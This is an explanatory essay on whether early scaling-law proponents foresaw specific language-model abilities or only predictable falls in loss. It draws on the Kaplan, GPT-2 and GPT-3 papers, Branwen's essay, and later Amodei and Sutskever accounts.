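# Did scaling proponents predict specific language model abilities, or only falling loss?

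## What does a scaling law predict, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Researchers call this next-token prediction.

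Three OpenAI models are central to the history. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described its performance. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but OpenAI withheld its parameter count, training data and amount of computation from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

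Before GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared, some researchers and writers believed that language models would keep becoming markedly more capable if developers made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power, or compute. From 2020, these scaling proponents could cite scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how fast prediction error falls as models, data or compute grow. The formulas contain no term for any task, so whether the proponents also foresaw what the models would be able to do is a separate question.

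### Loss, perplexity and units

The error in a scaling law is the loss. Researchers compute it on text the model has not seen by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was.

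Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens of a test sentence. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the average is 2 bits. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, and the average is 1.39 nats. Both averages describe the same performance in different units, since one bit is 0.693 nats.

Perplexity undoes the logarithm in the loss by raising 2 to the loss in bits, or *e* to the loss in nats. Both give 4 in this example, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to its technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). A model that had learned nothing and gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257, or a loss of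 10.8 nats.

Papers use both nats and bits, often without naming the unit. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports losses in nats, while *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) uses base-2 logarithms, which give values in bits.

### The formula and its track record

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, so long as neither of the other two is the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Brown and colleagues then extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with the GPT-3 family and printed this fit:

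L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

In the formula L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, L is the loss per token and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.57 × 0.675 = 1.73. For a model trained with a thousand times more compute, C is 3.64 million and the predicted loss is 2.57 × 0.484 = 1.24.

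The exponent is small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 28 percent.

Scaling laws have predicted loss well. The largest GPT-3 model had a loss close to the trend set by the smaller ones. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Its prediction, made shortly after GPT-4's training run started, was very close to the final loss on the company's internal codebase.

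That curve had an extra constant, L = aC^b + c, which matters for long extrapolations. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret it as the irreducible loss, which remains even for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. Only the loss due to the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones can shrink. The GPT-3 formula has no such constant, so it implies that loss would go to zero with enough compute, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten somewhere. Henighan and colleagues could not tell where, because even the largest language models of 2020 were too far from the irreducible loss to give a meaningful estimate of it. More recently, Yan and colleagues have described the loss of very large models as falling more slowly than the law implies. The figure of 1.24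 therefore depends on the line staying straight, and is too low if the line flattens.

### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern Branwen's widely read essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applies the same formula and gets the same 1.73 and 1.24. It also says that GPT-3 "halved" GPT-2's loss from about 3.3, but that comparison mixes units. Branwen read a perplexity of roughly 10 off a chart in the GPT-2 paper and took its base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits, while the 1.73 is in nats.

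Henighan and colleagues give the unit of the GPT-3 fit as nats per token. They write the fit as (C / 3.47 × 10^8)^(−0.048), which multiplies out to the same formula, with 2.57 in front. The size law in Kaplan and colleagues, also in nats, gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Since 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10, that is a perplexity of 10; a loss of 3.3 nats would mean a perplexity of 27. The documentation for nanoGPT, an open-source program for training small models of this type, lists a measured loss of 2.54 for the largest GPT-2 on a public imitation of its training data. Some of the excess over 2.30 is expected because the imitation is not an exact match.

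| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | −25% |
| Loss in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | −25% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 5.7 | −43% |

The loss fell by about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different text, although they share a tokenizer.

The slip affects an argument in the essay. Branwen asks what another 30 percent improvement would bring, given how much GPT-3 gained from a 50 percent drop, which makes the next thousandfold increase in compute look like a smaller step than the last one. In matching units, the last step was 25 percent and the projected one is 28 percent, so if anything the slip weakened Branwen's case. Equal steps in loss may not bring equal gains in ability, though, and Branwen answers "Not that I know of" to the question of whether anyone could say what larger models would learn.

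### Why the average hides abilities

The loss that a scaling law predicts is an average over all kinds of text, and the formula doesn't show how much faster some kinds will improve than others. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both tested on Penn Treebank and LAMBADA without special training. On Penn Treebank, an old collection of news text, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3. This is a drop in loss from 3.58 to 3.02 nats, or about a sixth. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage that makes sense only with a good deal of preceding context, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0. The loss roughly halved, from 2.16 to 1.10 nats. Part of LAMBADA had leaked into GPT-3's training text, though Brown and colleagues judged the effect negligible.

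A single skill can have a tiny effect on a model's average loss over a test set. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman called Janelle who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things." A model that has no grasp of gendered pronouns and picks "he" or "she" at random would have one more bit of loss on this sentence than a model that always gets the pronoun right. The sentence is about 70 characters long, so the difference is under 0.02 bits per character, even though any human reader would notice the error. Most sentences contain no such choice, so the average difference over ordinary text is even smaller.

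The same calculation works with the GPT-3 formula. If one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, the loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 nats to 0.1. The average loss over all tokens drops by only 0.0045 nats, or about a quarter of one percent of GPT-3's loss. According to the formula, 6 percent more compute would lower the loss by the same amount. A model could therefore go from useless to competent at arithmetic while its average loss changed too little to see on a plot.

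Abilities need not arrive abruptly for any of this to hold, but the loss on individual tokens often does fall abruptly, and the smooth curve may just be the sum of many such falls. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked single tokens over more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a fairly short interval, and settled on a lower plateau. The drops had much the same shape for all tokens but came at different times. Many came early and progressively fewer came later, following a power law. When the team combined the measured timings with one standard shape of drop, they closely matched the slope of the overall loss curve, whether they varied training time, data or model size.

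On this account, a scaling law describes how many tokens a model learns to predict at each stage, but not which ones. Loss on the same token dropped at about the same point in repeated runs with different random seeds, so the timing may be predictable. But Wang and colleagues got their timings by measuring runs, not from the overall loss curve.

Tracking the loss on individual tokens may also be too coarse to show when a model learns a skill. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose losses fell together. The groups corresponded to digit positions but did not reveal the skill of carrying. Carrying appeared only when they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving. The split helped because one answer can depend on several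 skills learned at different times. Addition is a toy setting, but the method also found interpretable groups in English text.

Kaplan and colleagues were aware of the general point, and remarked that smooth change in the loss can mask qualitative change in what a model does. (Whether benchmark scores jump suddenly as models grow is a separate dispute.)

Loss is still relevant to ability. Brown and colleagues reported that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks. Henighan and colleagues retrained image models to classify pictures and found that accuracy kept improving with model size even where the original loss had nearly leveled off, which suggests that the last small reductions in loss can matter a lot. These results are good reasons to expect a model with lower loss to be better in general, but they are much less helpful for predicting whether it will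 be able to do one particular thing.

### Four kinds of forecast

Three terms for model abilities recur in the record. In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Early writing often calls it few-shot learning or meta-learning. Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack but larger models have, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

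Forecasts about such things differ in how much they commit the forecaster to. Here are four invented ones, all imagined as written in 2019, with chess as the ability in question:

- Loss forecast (the loss or perplexity alone): "A model trained with 3,000 petaflop/s-days will reach a loss below 1.8 nats per token on web text."
- General capability forecast (more capable models, but no ability named): "Models a hundred times larger will be far more useful than the ones we have."
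- Named-ability forecast (an ability, but no score, scale or date): "Large enough language models will learn to play chess from written games."
- Quantified ability forecast (an ability and a score, together with a scale or a date): "By the end of 2021 a language model will choose a legal move in 95 percent of chess positions."

The loss forecast is precise and could easily have failed, but a reader would have learned nothing about chess from it. Almost any progress would satisfy the general forecast. No failure can refute the named-ability forecast, because if a model plays badly, the forecaster can always say that a larger one will do better. That forecast could still have been useful in 2019 if most experts thought that text prediction would never lead to chess. Only the quantified forecast both concerns chess and can turn out false on a known date.

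A forecaster might try to predict chess ability from the loss by assuming, for example, that a model will play legal moves once its loss is below 1.8 nats. That would be a real forecast of an ability, but the assumption can't come from the scaling law itself, and the forecaster deserves credit only for writing it down before the model was trained.

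## What did scaling proponents write down before GPT-3?

Only documents written before GPT-3's release at the end of May 2020 can show that someone foresaw what the model would do, and there are few of them. Much of the evidence people cite comes from interviews in 2023 or later, in which researchers who had been right about scaling recalled what they used to believe. These recollections deserve less weight than anything written at the time, because people tend to remember their correct predictions as more confident and specific than they were.

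### Sutskever on large networks

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it built GPT-3, had argued since at least 2014 that large networks with enough data would work. In *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, a 2015 profile in MIT Technology Review, he pointed out that people recognize an object in a fraction of a second even though neurons are slow. The brain therefore has time for only a few sequential steps, each involving a great many neurons working in parallel. An artificial network with ten or fifteen layers also takes a few highly parallel steps, so some such network ought to be able to see as well as a person. The last step of the argument is that training will find good settings for a large network if they exist and there are enough labeled examples to determine them. Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had already made this claim in *Sequence to Sequence Learning*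 (2014), a paper on machine translation.

Sutskever made the same case in public. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, he and Google's Jeff Dean told audiences that large ten-layer networks could match people at perception tasks that take a tenth of a second. Both admitted that the excitement came from results, not theory. In O'Reilly's interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever said more broadly that the way to solve a problem is to get a lot of data and train a big network, though the network might not solve it perfectly.

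These forecasts name specific abilities in vision and speech recognition but are only general about language. The reasoning behind the language forecasts covers only tasks that a person can do in a split second, given labeled examples. Writing a program or working through a word problem takes a person minutes, so that reasoning is no basis for expecting a network of fixed depth to do either.

Sutskever was more specific in private. During a legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) released some of Sutskever's emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The company selected and partly redacted the emails, but the text was written before GPT-3. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that researchers could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that ideas mattered more than large computing clusters. By June 2017, he credited 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments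 quickly.

On July 12, 2017, he listed four things that should happen within three years. Robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, AIs would consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots, though none able to pass the Turing test. This is the closest thing in the record to a quantified ability forecast, because it names abilities, sets a deadline of July 2020, and gives a rough performance level for programming. By that date robotics was far from solved, no AI was winning programming competitions, and no neural network had proved a long-open theorem. The chatbot forecast is hard to grade because people disagree about what counts as convincing.

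Sutskever didn't tie any of this to text prediction. His June update to Musk had headings for computing power, the video game Dota 2, fast learning of new games, robotics, and self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other. He called self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). In July he expected researchers to find the right algorithm for AGI by experimenting with competitive simulations. He also listed ideas that were still missing, including how to get a system to use its understanding of one thing to learn another, such as going from counting to multiplication to word problems, and how to get it to adapt to situations it hadn't trained on. GPT-3 later did a little of both with a design from early 2018. Sutskever was right in 2017 that compute would matter a great deal, but he thought these abilities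 would require a new invention.

### Forecasts of machine intelligence as a whole

Other early proponents gave dates for intelligence in general. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer costing about $1,000 would match the processing power of animals from lizards to mice in the 2010s, and of humans in the 2020s. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected AGI in about 2028. Branwen cites both forecasts in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and gives them a lot of credit, but as they appear there, neither man names anything that a language model would be able to do. Branwen also quotes an even vaguer prediction that Sutskever made in the summer of 2019, that a network with enough compute and data "will do amazing things".

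The GPT-2 paper of February 2019 is more specific. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from examples in ordinary text, and the history of in-context learning starts with that speculation.

### "More is different"

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Amodei and Brown co-wrote the paper and Sutskever commented on drafts, so it is good evidence of what the people about to build GPT-3 were willing to publish.

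Their discussion section contains one general forecast. They wrote that the results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better", and that larger models will also learn more from each example than researchers had appreciated. This may be less of a claim about ability than it seems, because the paper mainly measures performance by the loss. They listed whether a lower loss would bring better results on language tasks as an important question to investigate.

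They then explained that the loss might be a poor guide because its smooth improvement "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability." They quoted the slogan "more is different", the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson about how large systems behave in ways that aren't apparent from the laws of their parts. They compared the loss to the economy, where total output grows fairly smoothly but the growth curve doesn't show which technologies lie behind it. Someone who extrapolated American output per person from 1900 could have come reasonably close to the figure for 2000 without foreseeing antibiotics or transistors.

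Four months before GPT-3, its future builders warned in this passage that new abilities could appear even as loss followed a straight line on a chart. They deserve some credit for that, but they named no ability, and the analogy implies that they couldn't have used the chart to predict which ones would appear.

The boldest numerical forecast in the paper was a limit on performance. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models, so that the amount of training text would grow only as about the 0.26 power of compute. Their data law gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. With enough compute, their compute law predicts a loss below that minimum, so at least one of the laws must fail. The two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They conjectured that language models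 of this type would reach their maximum performance at roughly this point, having extracted all the reliable information in text. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

On the central estimate, GPT-3 was within a factor of three of the conjectured ceiling in compute, having used 3,640 petaflop/s-days for a predicted loss of 1.73. The conflict between the laws turned out to depend on the advice to add text slowly. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI and by then ran its rival Anthropic, described a different rule, that model size and data should each grow as the square root of compute. With that much text, the data law's predicted loss falls almost as fast as the compute law's (exponents of 0.0475 and 0.050), and the two predictions cross at a much larger amount of compute.

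### What Amodei remembers

Amodei is often named as the person who saw scaling coming earliest, and the main exhibit is a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". What it contained is known from his own later account. He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo's claim was that clever new methods matter little, and that only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

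1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) that can keep scaling, such as next-token prediction or a goal in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards
6. and 7. normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network from becoming unstable as it trains

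Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either date is well before GPT-3. By his account, he meant the hypothesis to cover language models as well as the systems that researchers were then scaling up for robotics and for games such as Go, Dota and StarCraft. The memo was therefore a very broad forecast of general capability. In it, he explained how to get better results on whatever the objective rewards, but he did not predict which abilities would follow from predicting text.

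He also told Patel that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, he "wasn't sure" and gave it perhaps a 50 percent chance, which he thought was much higher than anyone else's estimate. It isn't entirely clear what outcome he meant, but since they were discussing AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", he probably meant something at that level and not just a better GPT-2.

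In 2023, Amodei remembered that year differently. He told the investor Anjney Midha that GPT-2 had convinced him, because predicting the next word is so rich an objective that "it just absolutely has to work." This account makes him sound much more confident in 2019 than his 2026 account does. The two may be about different claims, since someone could be certain that larger models would improve and still doubt that they would reach the level of a genius. Without a document from 2019, there is no way to tell which account is more accurate. He also told Midha that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs had surprised him.

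Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview, has the fullest account of how Amodei came to his view of scaling. While working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014, he found that adding layers, data and training time improved the system in very regular ways. He assumed at first that this was true only of speech. Shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn," and he took this to mean that the pattern was general. He then saw it again in Dota and robotics. Seeing a trend hold in one field after another is a respectable basis for expecting it in the next, but it doesn't show which specific abilities a system will have.

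Sorted by the kind of forecast, the record looks like this:

| Date | Forecast | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Moravec: cheap computers match human processing power in the 2020s | Published then | General capability, dated |
| 2009 | Legg: AGI in about 2028 | Branwen's report | General capability, dated |
| 2014–15 | Sutskever: large networks will match fast human perception | Published then | Named ability (vision, speech) |
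| July 2017 | Sutskever: robotics, a theorem, programming contests and chatbots by 2020 | Private email, released in 2024 | Quantified ability, roughly |
| 2017 or 2018 | Amodei: the Big Blob of Compute memo | Recollection | General capability |
| Summer 2019 | Sutskever: compute and data will do amazing things | Quoted in 2020 | General capability |
| 2019 | Amodei: about 50 percent that scaling goes all the way | Recollection | General capability |
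| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues: loss keeps falling along a power law | Published then | Loss, with a general forecast |

### From letter frequencies to logic

Many of these forecasts were based on a theoretical argument that predicting text well enough eventually requires reasoning. If that argument is sound, proponents had grounds for expecting particular abilities, even if they wrote few of them down.

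Branwen's essay, which came out with GPT-3, describes in stages how a language model learns to predict text. Its numbers are rough and come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | about 5 |
| Which words exist, with spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
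| Which words tend to occur near each other | under 3 |
| How the order of words affects meaning | about 2 |
| Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | 1–2 |
| (Human readers, for comparison) | about 0.7 |

The model improves quickly at first because every character of text carries information about letter frequencies. Spelling takes longer because any given word appears only occasionally. Next, the model learns that "Washington" is more likely in a passage that mentions "Jefferson", and then that it is even more likely right after "Jefferson was President after". By this stage, the output has begun to make sense.

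A model at a loss of 1 to 2 bits per character can write a few sentences that sound human, but then it describes someone as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, or it predicts that ice cream in a freezer will melt. Such errors are rare in any one stretch of text, and correcting one may lower the average loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. But the easier improvements have already been made, so the model can only lower its loss further by keeping track of who is alive, what freezers do, what follows from what, and what each of a dozen people scheming at a dinner party believes about the others. A model that predicted text as well as a person in every case, including conversations, analogy tests and mathematics lessons, could do any job that consists of writing text.

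The idea that a model must learn about the world to predict text well is older than GPT-3. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper by Ronan Collobert and colleagues, who noted that simple statistical models of English were within about 0.2 bits per character of human guessers, and asked whether closing that gap could teach a machine grammar and "the nature of the world". Amodei made a similar argument to Patel in 2023. He said that a model has to know the answer to continue "two plus two equals", and has to work out what Mary believes to continue a story in which Chuck removes an object while she is out of the room. He said that he had held this view "abstractly" before GPT-1 made it concrete. If he had published those examples in 2017, they would count as forecasts of two specific abilities, arithmetic and reasoning about other minds.

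### What the argument can and cannot predict

The core of the argument is sound. Suppose a model lacks some ability, and this adds *d* nats to its loss on each token where the ability matters. If those tokens make up a share *p* of all text, the model's average loss must be at least *p* × *d* above the irreducible loss, because its average loss on the other tokens can't be lower than the irreducible loss. A model that gets closer than that must have at least part of the ability, and the same reasoning applies to every skill that helps predict text.

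But in the earlier arithmetic example, *p* × *d* is only 0.0045 nats per token, so the argument guarantees some arithmetic only once a model's loss is within that margin of the irreducible loss. Nobody in 2020 knew the irreducible loss nearly that precisely. If the ceiling conjectured by Kaplan and colleagues is off by a factor of ten in compute, the loss at the ceiling changes by about 0.2 nats, roughly forty times the margin.

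A model may learn arithmetic long before it has to, and GPT-3 did learn some, but the argument doesn't predict how early this happens or the order in which abilities arise. The order depends on both how much each ability lowers the loss and how hard it is to learn, and the argument doesn't account for difficulty.

Even the human benchmark is uncertain, because two ways of estimating it disagree about whether GPT-3 had passed it. Kaplan and colleagues give an average of 4.3 characters per token for their web text, so GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.50 bits per token is about 0.58 bits per character. That is below the 0.7 that Branwen gives for people, although GPT-3 plainly did not write or reason as well as a person. Differences in the text can explain this, since people guessed letters in one kind of writing and the model predicted another. In a footnote, Branwen used other comparisons, including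 the LAMBADA test, and guessed that GPT-3 had about twice a person's loss. Closing that gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute if the trend held.

Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing before GPT-3. It felt like a magic trick. Computer science has plenty of methods that solve every problem in theory but are useless in practice because they need impossible amounts of computation, and text prediction could have been another. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists, because the signal is so faint. The models might be far too small, or might need a different architecture to handle abstraction. Or training might never get past absorbing facts and surface patterns, since there is always another fact to absorb.

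These were all reasonable doubts in 2019, and it took experiments, rather than the argument itself, to answer them. Branwen admits he suspected, from the results of several other large models, that the scaling curves had begun to bend and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. Amodei still took one of the doubts seriously in 2023. He told Patel that if scaling ever stalled, his explanation would be that the tokens that matter most for something like advanced programming are too rare, so training concentrates on other things.

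### The proponents' verdicts on themselves

In the essay, Branwen calls the progress of the 2010s "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to the right people, and names Moravec, Legg, Sutskever, Amodei and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. But elsewhere in the essay, Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these results would happen where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of."

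Branwen seems to have thought that scaling proponents correctly predicted that large networks would become powerful, without predicting the details. In a December 2020 footnote, Branwen wrote that almost no researcher would go on record about which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, just as nobody was on record as having successfully predicted the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. This is a strong concession from one of the most enthusiastic scaling proponents, but it depends on how much Branwen knew of what people had written, and private documents like Sutskever's emails were not yet public. Branwen also challenged skeptics in the essay by asking whether they had predicted abilities like GPT-3's in writing, a test that proponents would also have failed by Branwen's own account.

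Amodei made the same distinction in 2023. When Patel asked whether anyone could say at what loss a given ability would appear, Amodei answered that the loss is "super predictable", sometimes to several significant figures, whereas specific abilities are "very hard to predict". While working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, he and his colleagues had not known when the models would learn to do arithmetic or write code. He compared this to the weather, which is predictable on average but not on a particular day.

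He also did not claim to have been right about every aspect of scaling. After GPT-3, he thought the model had captured much of the essence of language, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning might now be more efficient than scaling further. In the same interview, he said he had been "wrong about most things", and that being right about a tenth of them is enough to put someone well ahead.

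The most formal statement is Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which argues that large models combine a predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict in advance. Its co-authors include Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei, along with Brown and Mann, who are listed first on the GPT-3 paper, so the argument comes from the people best placed to claim they had known which abilities would appear.

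They did think one part of the general forecast had held up. Lower loss tends to go with better average scores across many tasks, which they called smooth general capability scaling. They added that progress on any single task need not be smooth. Their first example of an abrupt change was three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8 percent of the time, and the full model 80 percent.

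Ganguli and colleagues gave a second reason for the failure to predict abilities, unrelated to sudden jumps. A language model accepts any text as input, so no one can list everything it might be able to do, and some abilities go unnoticed until a user happens to ask for them. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. A forecaster in 2019 would have had to think of an ability before predicting when it would arrive.

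This testimony may be biased. The paper argued partly for policies to make AI development safer, and unpredictable abilities strengthen that argument, so its authors had a motive to stress surprise as well as a motive to claim foresight. But their account agrees with what several of them wrote in January 2020, before they knew how GPT-3 would turn out.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws reduce the risk of investing in a larger model even when nobody can predict how well it will do at a particular task. This helps to explain why scaling proponents wrote down so few forecasts of specific abilities. A company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on GPT-3 needed to believe that a lower loss would bring some useful abilities, and it could find out which ones after training.

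## Was in-context learning foreseen?

In-context learning is the ability scaling proponents have the best claim to have foreseen. OpenAI argued in print 15 months before GPT-3 that language models would learn tasks from text and get better at this with more compute and data.

### The hypothesis of February 2019

When the GPT-2 paper came out, neural networks were usually trained for a language task on thousands of labeled examples. Radford and colleagues suggested in the paper that ordinary text might be enough. A system that handles many tasks has to produce the right output for a given input and task, and people can write all three as text. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the instruction "translate to french" followed by an English sentence and a French one. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible also predicts the French part as well as possible,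 so it can translate.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners," the GPT-2 paper, also gave a reason to prefer web text to labeled data. Machine learning systems then needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well, so a system meant to generalize across tasks might need hundreds to thousands of tasks. The two most ambitious projects had trained on 10 and 17. Building enough datasets by hand was impractical, but the web contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks. For example, one page in GPT-2's training data demonstrates translation by quoting a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

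Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model "will begin to learn to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated" in text, because doing so would help it predict the text. They already had a little evidence. Large models had learned several tasks this way in a simplified setup, though much more slowly than with labeled data, and another group's model had learned to translate names while being trained to write Wikipedia articles.

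They then tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, which they called the zero-shot setting. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, it scored 55 F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. People score 89, but GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had been trained on more than 127,000 examples. Some of this success was shallow, since GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its news summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. They got much worse without the prompt "TL;DR:", so the prompt clearly steered GPT-2 toward summarizing.

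GPT-2 also translated French into English well enough to beat some early systems that had learned without paired sentences, though it scored only a third as high as the best system of that kind. Its ability to translate surprised the researchers because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French.

"Zero-shot" was a misleading name for some of these tests, because the translation prompt contained pairs of English and French sentences and the trivia prompt contained sample questions with answers. This is few-shot prompting, the method that later made GPT-3 famous. OpenAI had therefore already seen a weak form of in-context learning by February 2019, and the remaining thing to predict was how much it would improve.

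### What OpenAI expected from larger models

The GPT-2 paper says that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks" as models grew, meaning that each doubling of the parameters added about the same number of points. This only loosely described the paper's four models, which had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling between the two smallest models but only 3 between the two largest.

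OpenAI did not say in the paper that the trend would continue, but it did in the accompanying announcement. It wrote that since these tasks are a subset of language modeling, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data," and added that others had published similar hypotheses. OpenAI had given an earlier hint in its June 2018 post on GPT-1, reporting that the model could begin to do tasks it had never trained on, and that its scores on multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the underlying language model improved.

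The February 2019 statement was a genuine forecast. In it, OpenAI predicted that performance on question answering, reading comprehension, summarization and translation would improve with more compute and data, both of which it went on to increase. But it gave no score, model size or deadline, and it didn't predict that a model would learn an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples, which is what most impressed people about GPT-3.

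The researchers' plans also suggest modest expectations. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice and said they would next look into fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples). They didn't say that they expected prompting to rival fine-tuning within 15 months.

### The GPT-3 experiment

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues stated the hypothesis more directly. They reasoned that because loss falls smoothly with scale and in-context learning depends on absorbing many skills into the model's parameters, it was "plausible that in-context learning abilities might show similarly strong gains with scale." To test this, they trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens.

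They compared three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the one-shot condition it also contained one worked example, and in the few-shot condition it contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Examples helped the largest model enormously on some tasks and hardly at all on others:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
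| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (reading, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues also averaged accuracy across 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size and the few-shot average rose faster, so larger models gained more from examples. They warned against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark, but the widening gap is the best evidence for their hypothesis. A larger model could score higher zero-shot just because it knows more, but a growing gap suggests that it also makes better use of its prompt. On LAMBADA, putting fill-in-the-blank examples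 in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10.

The hypothesis failed on some tasks. GPT-3 was no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with 32 examples and several phrasings of the prompt. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored at chance and GPT-3 did only somewhat better.

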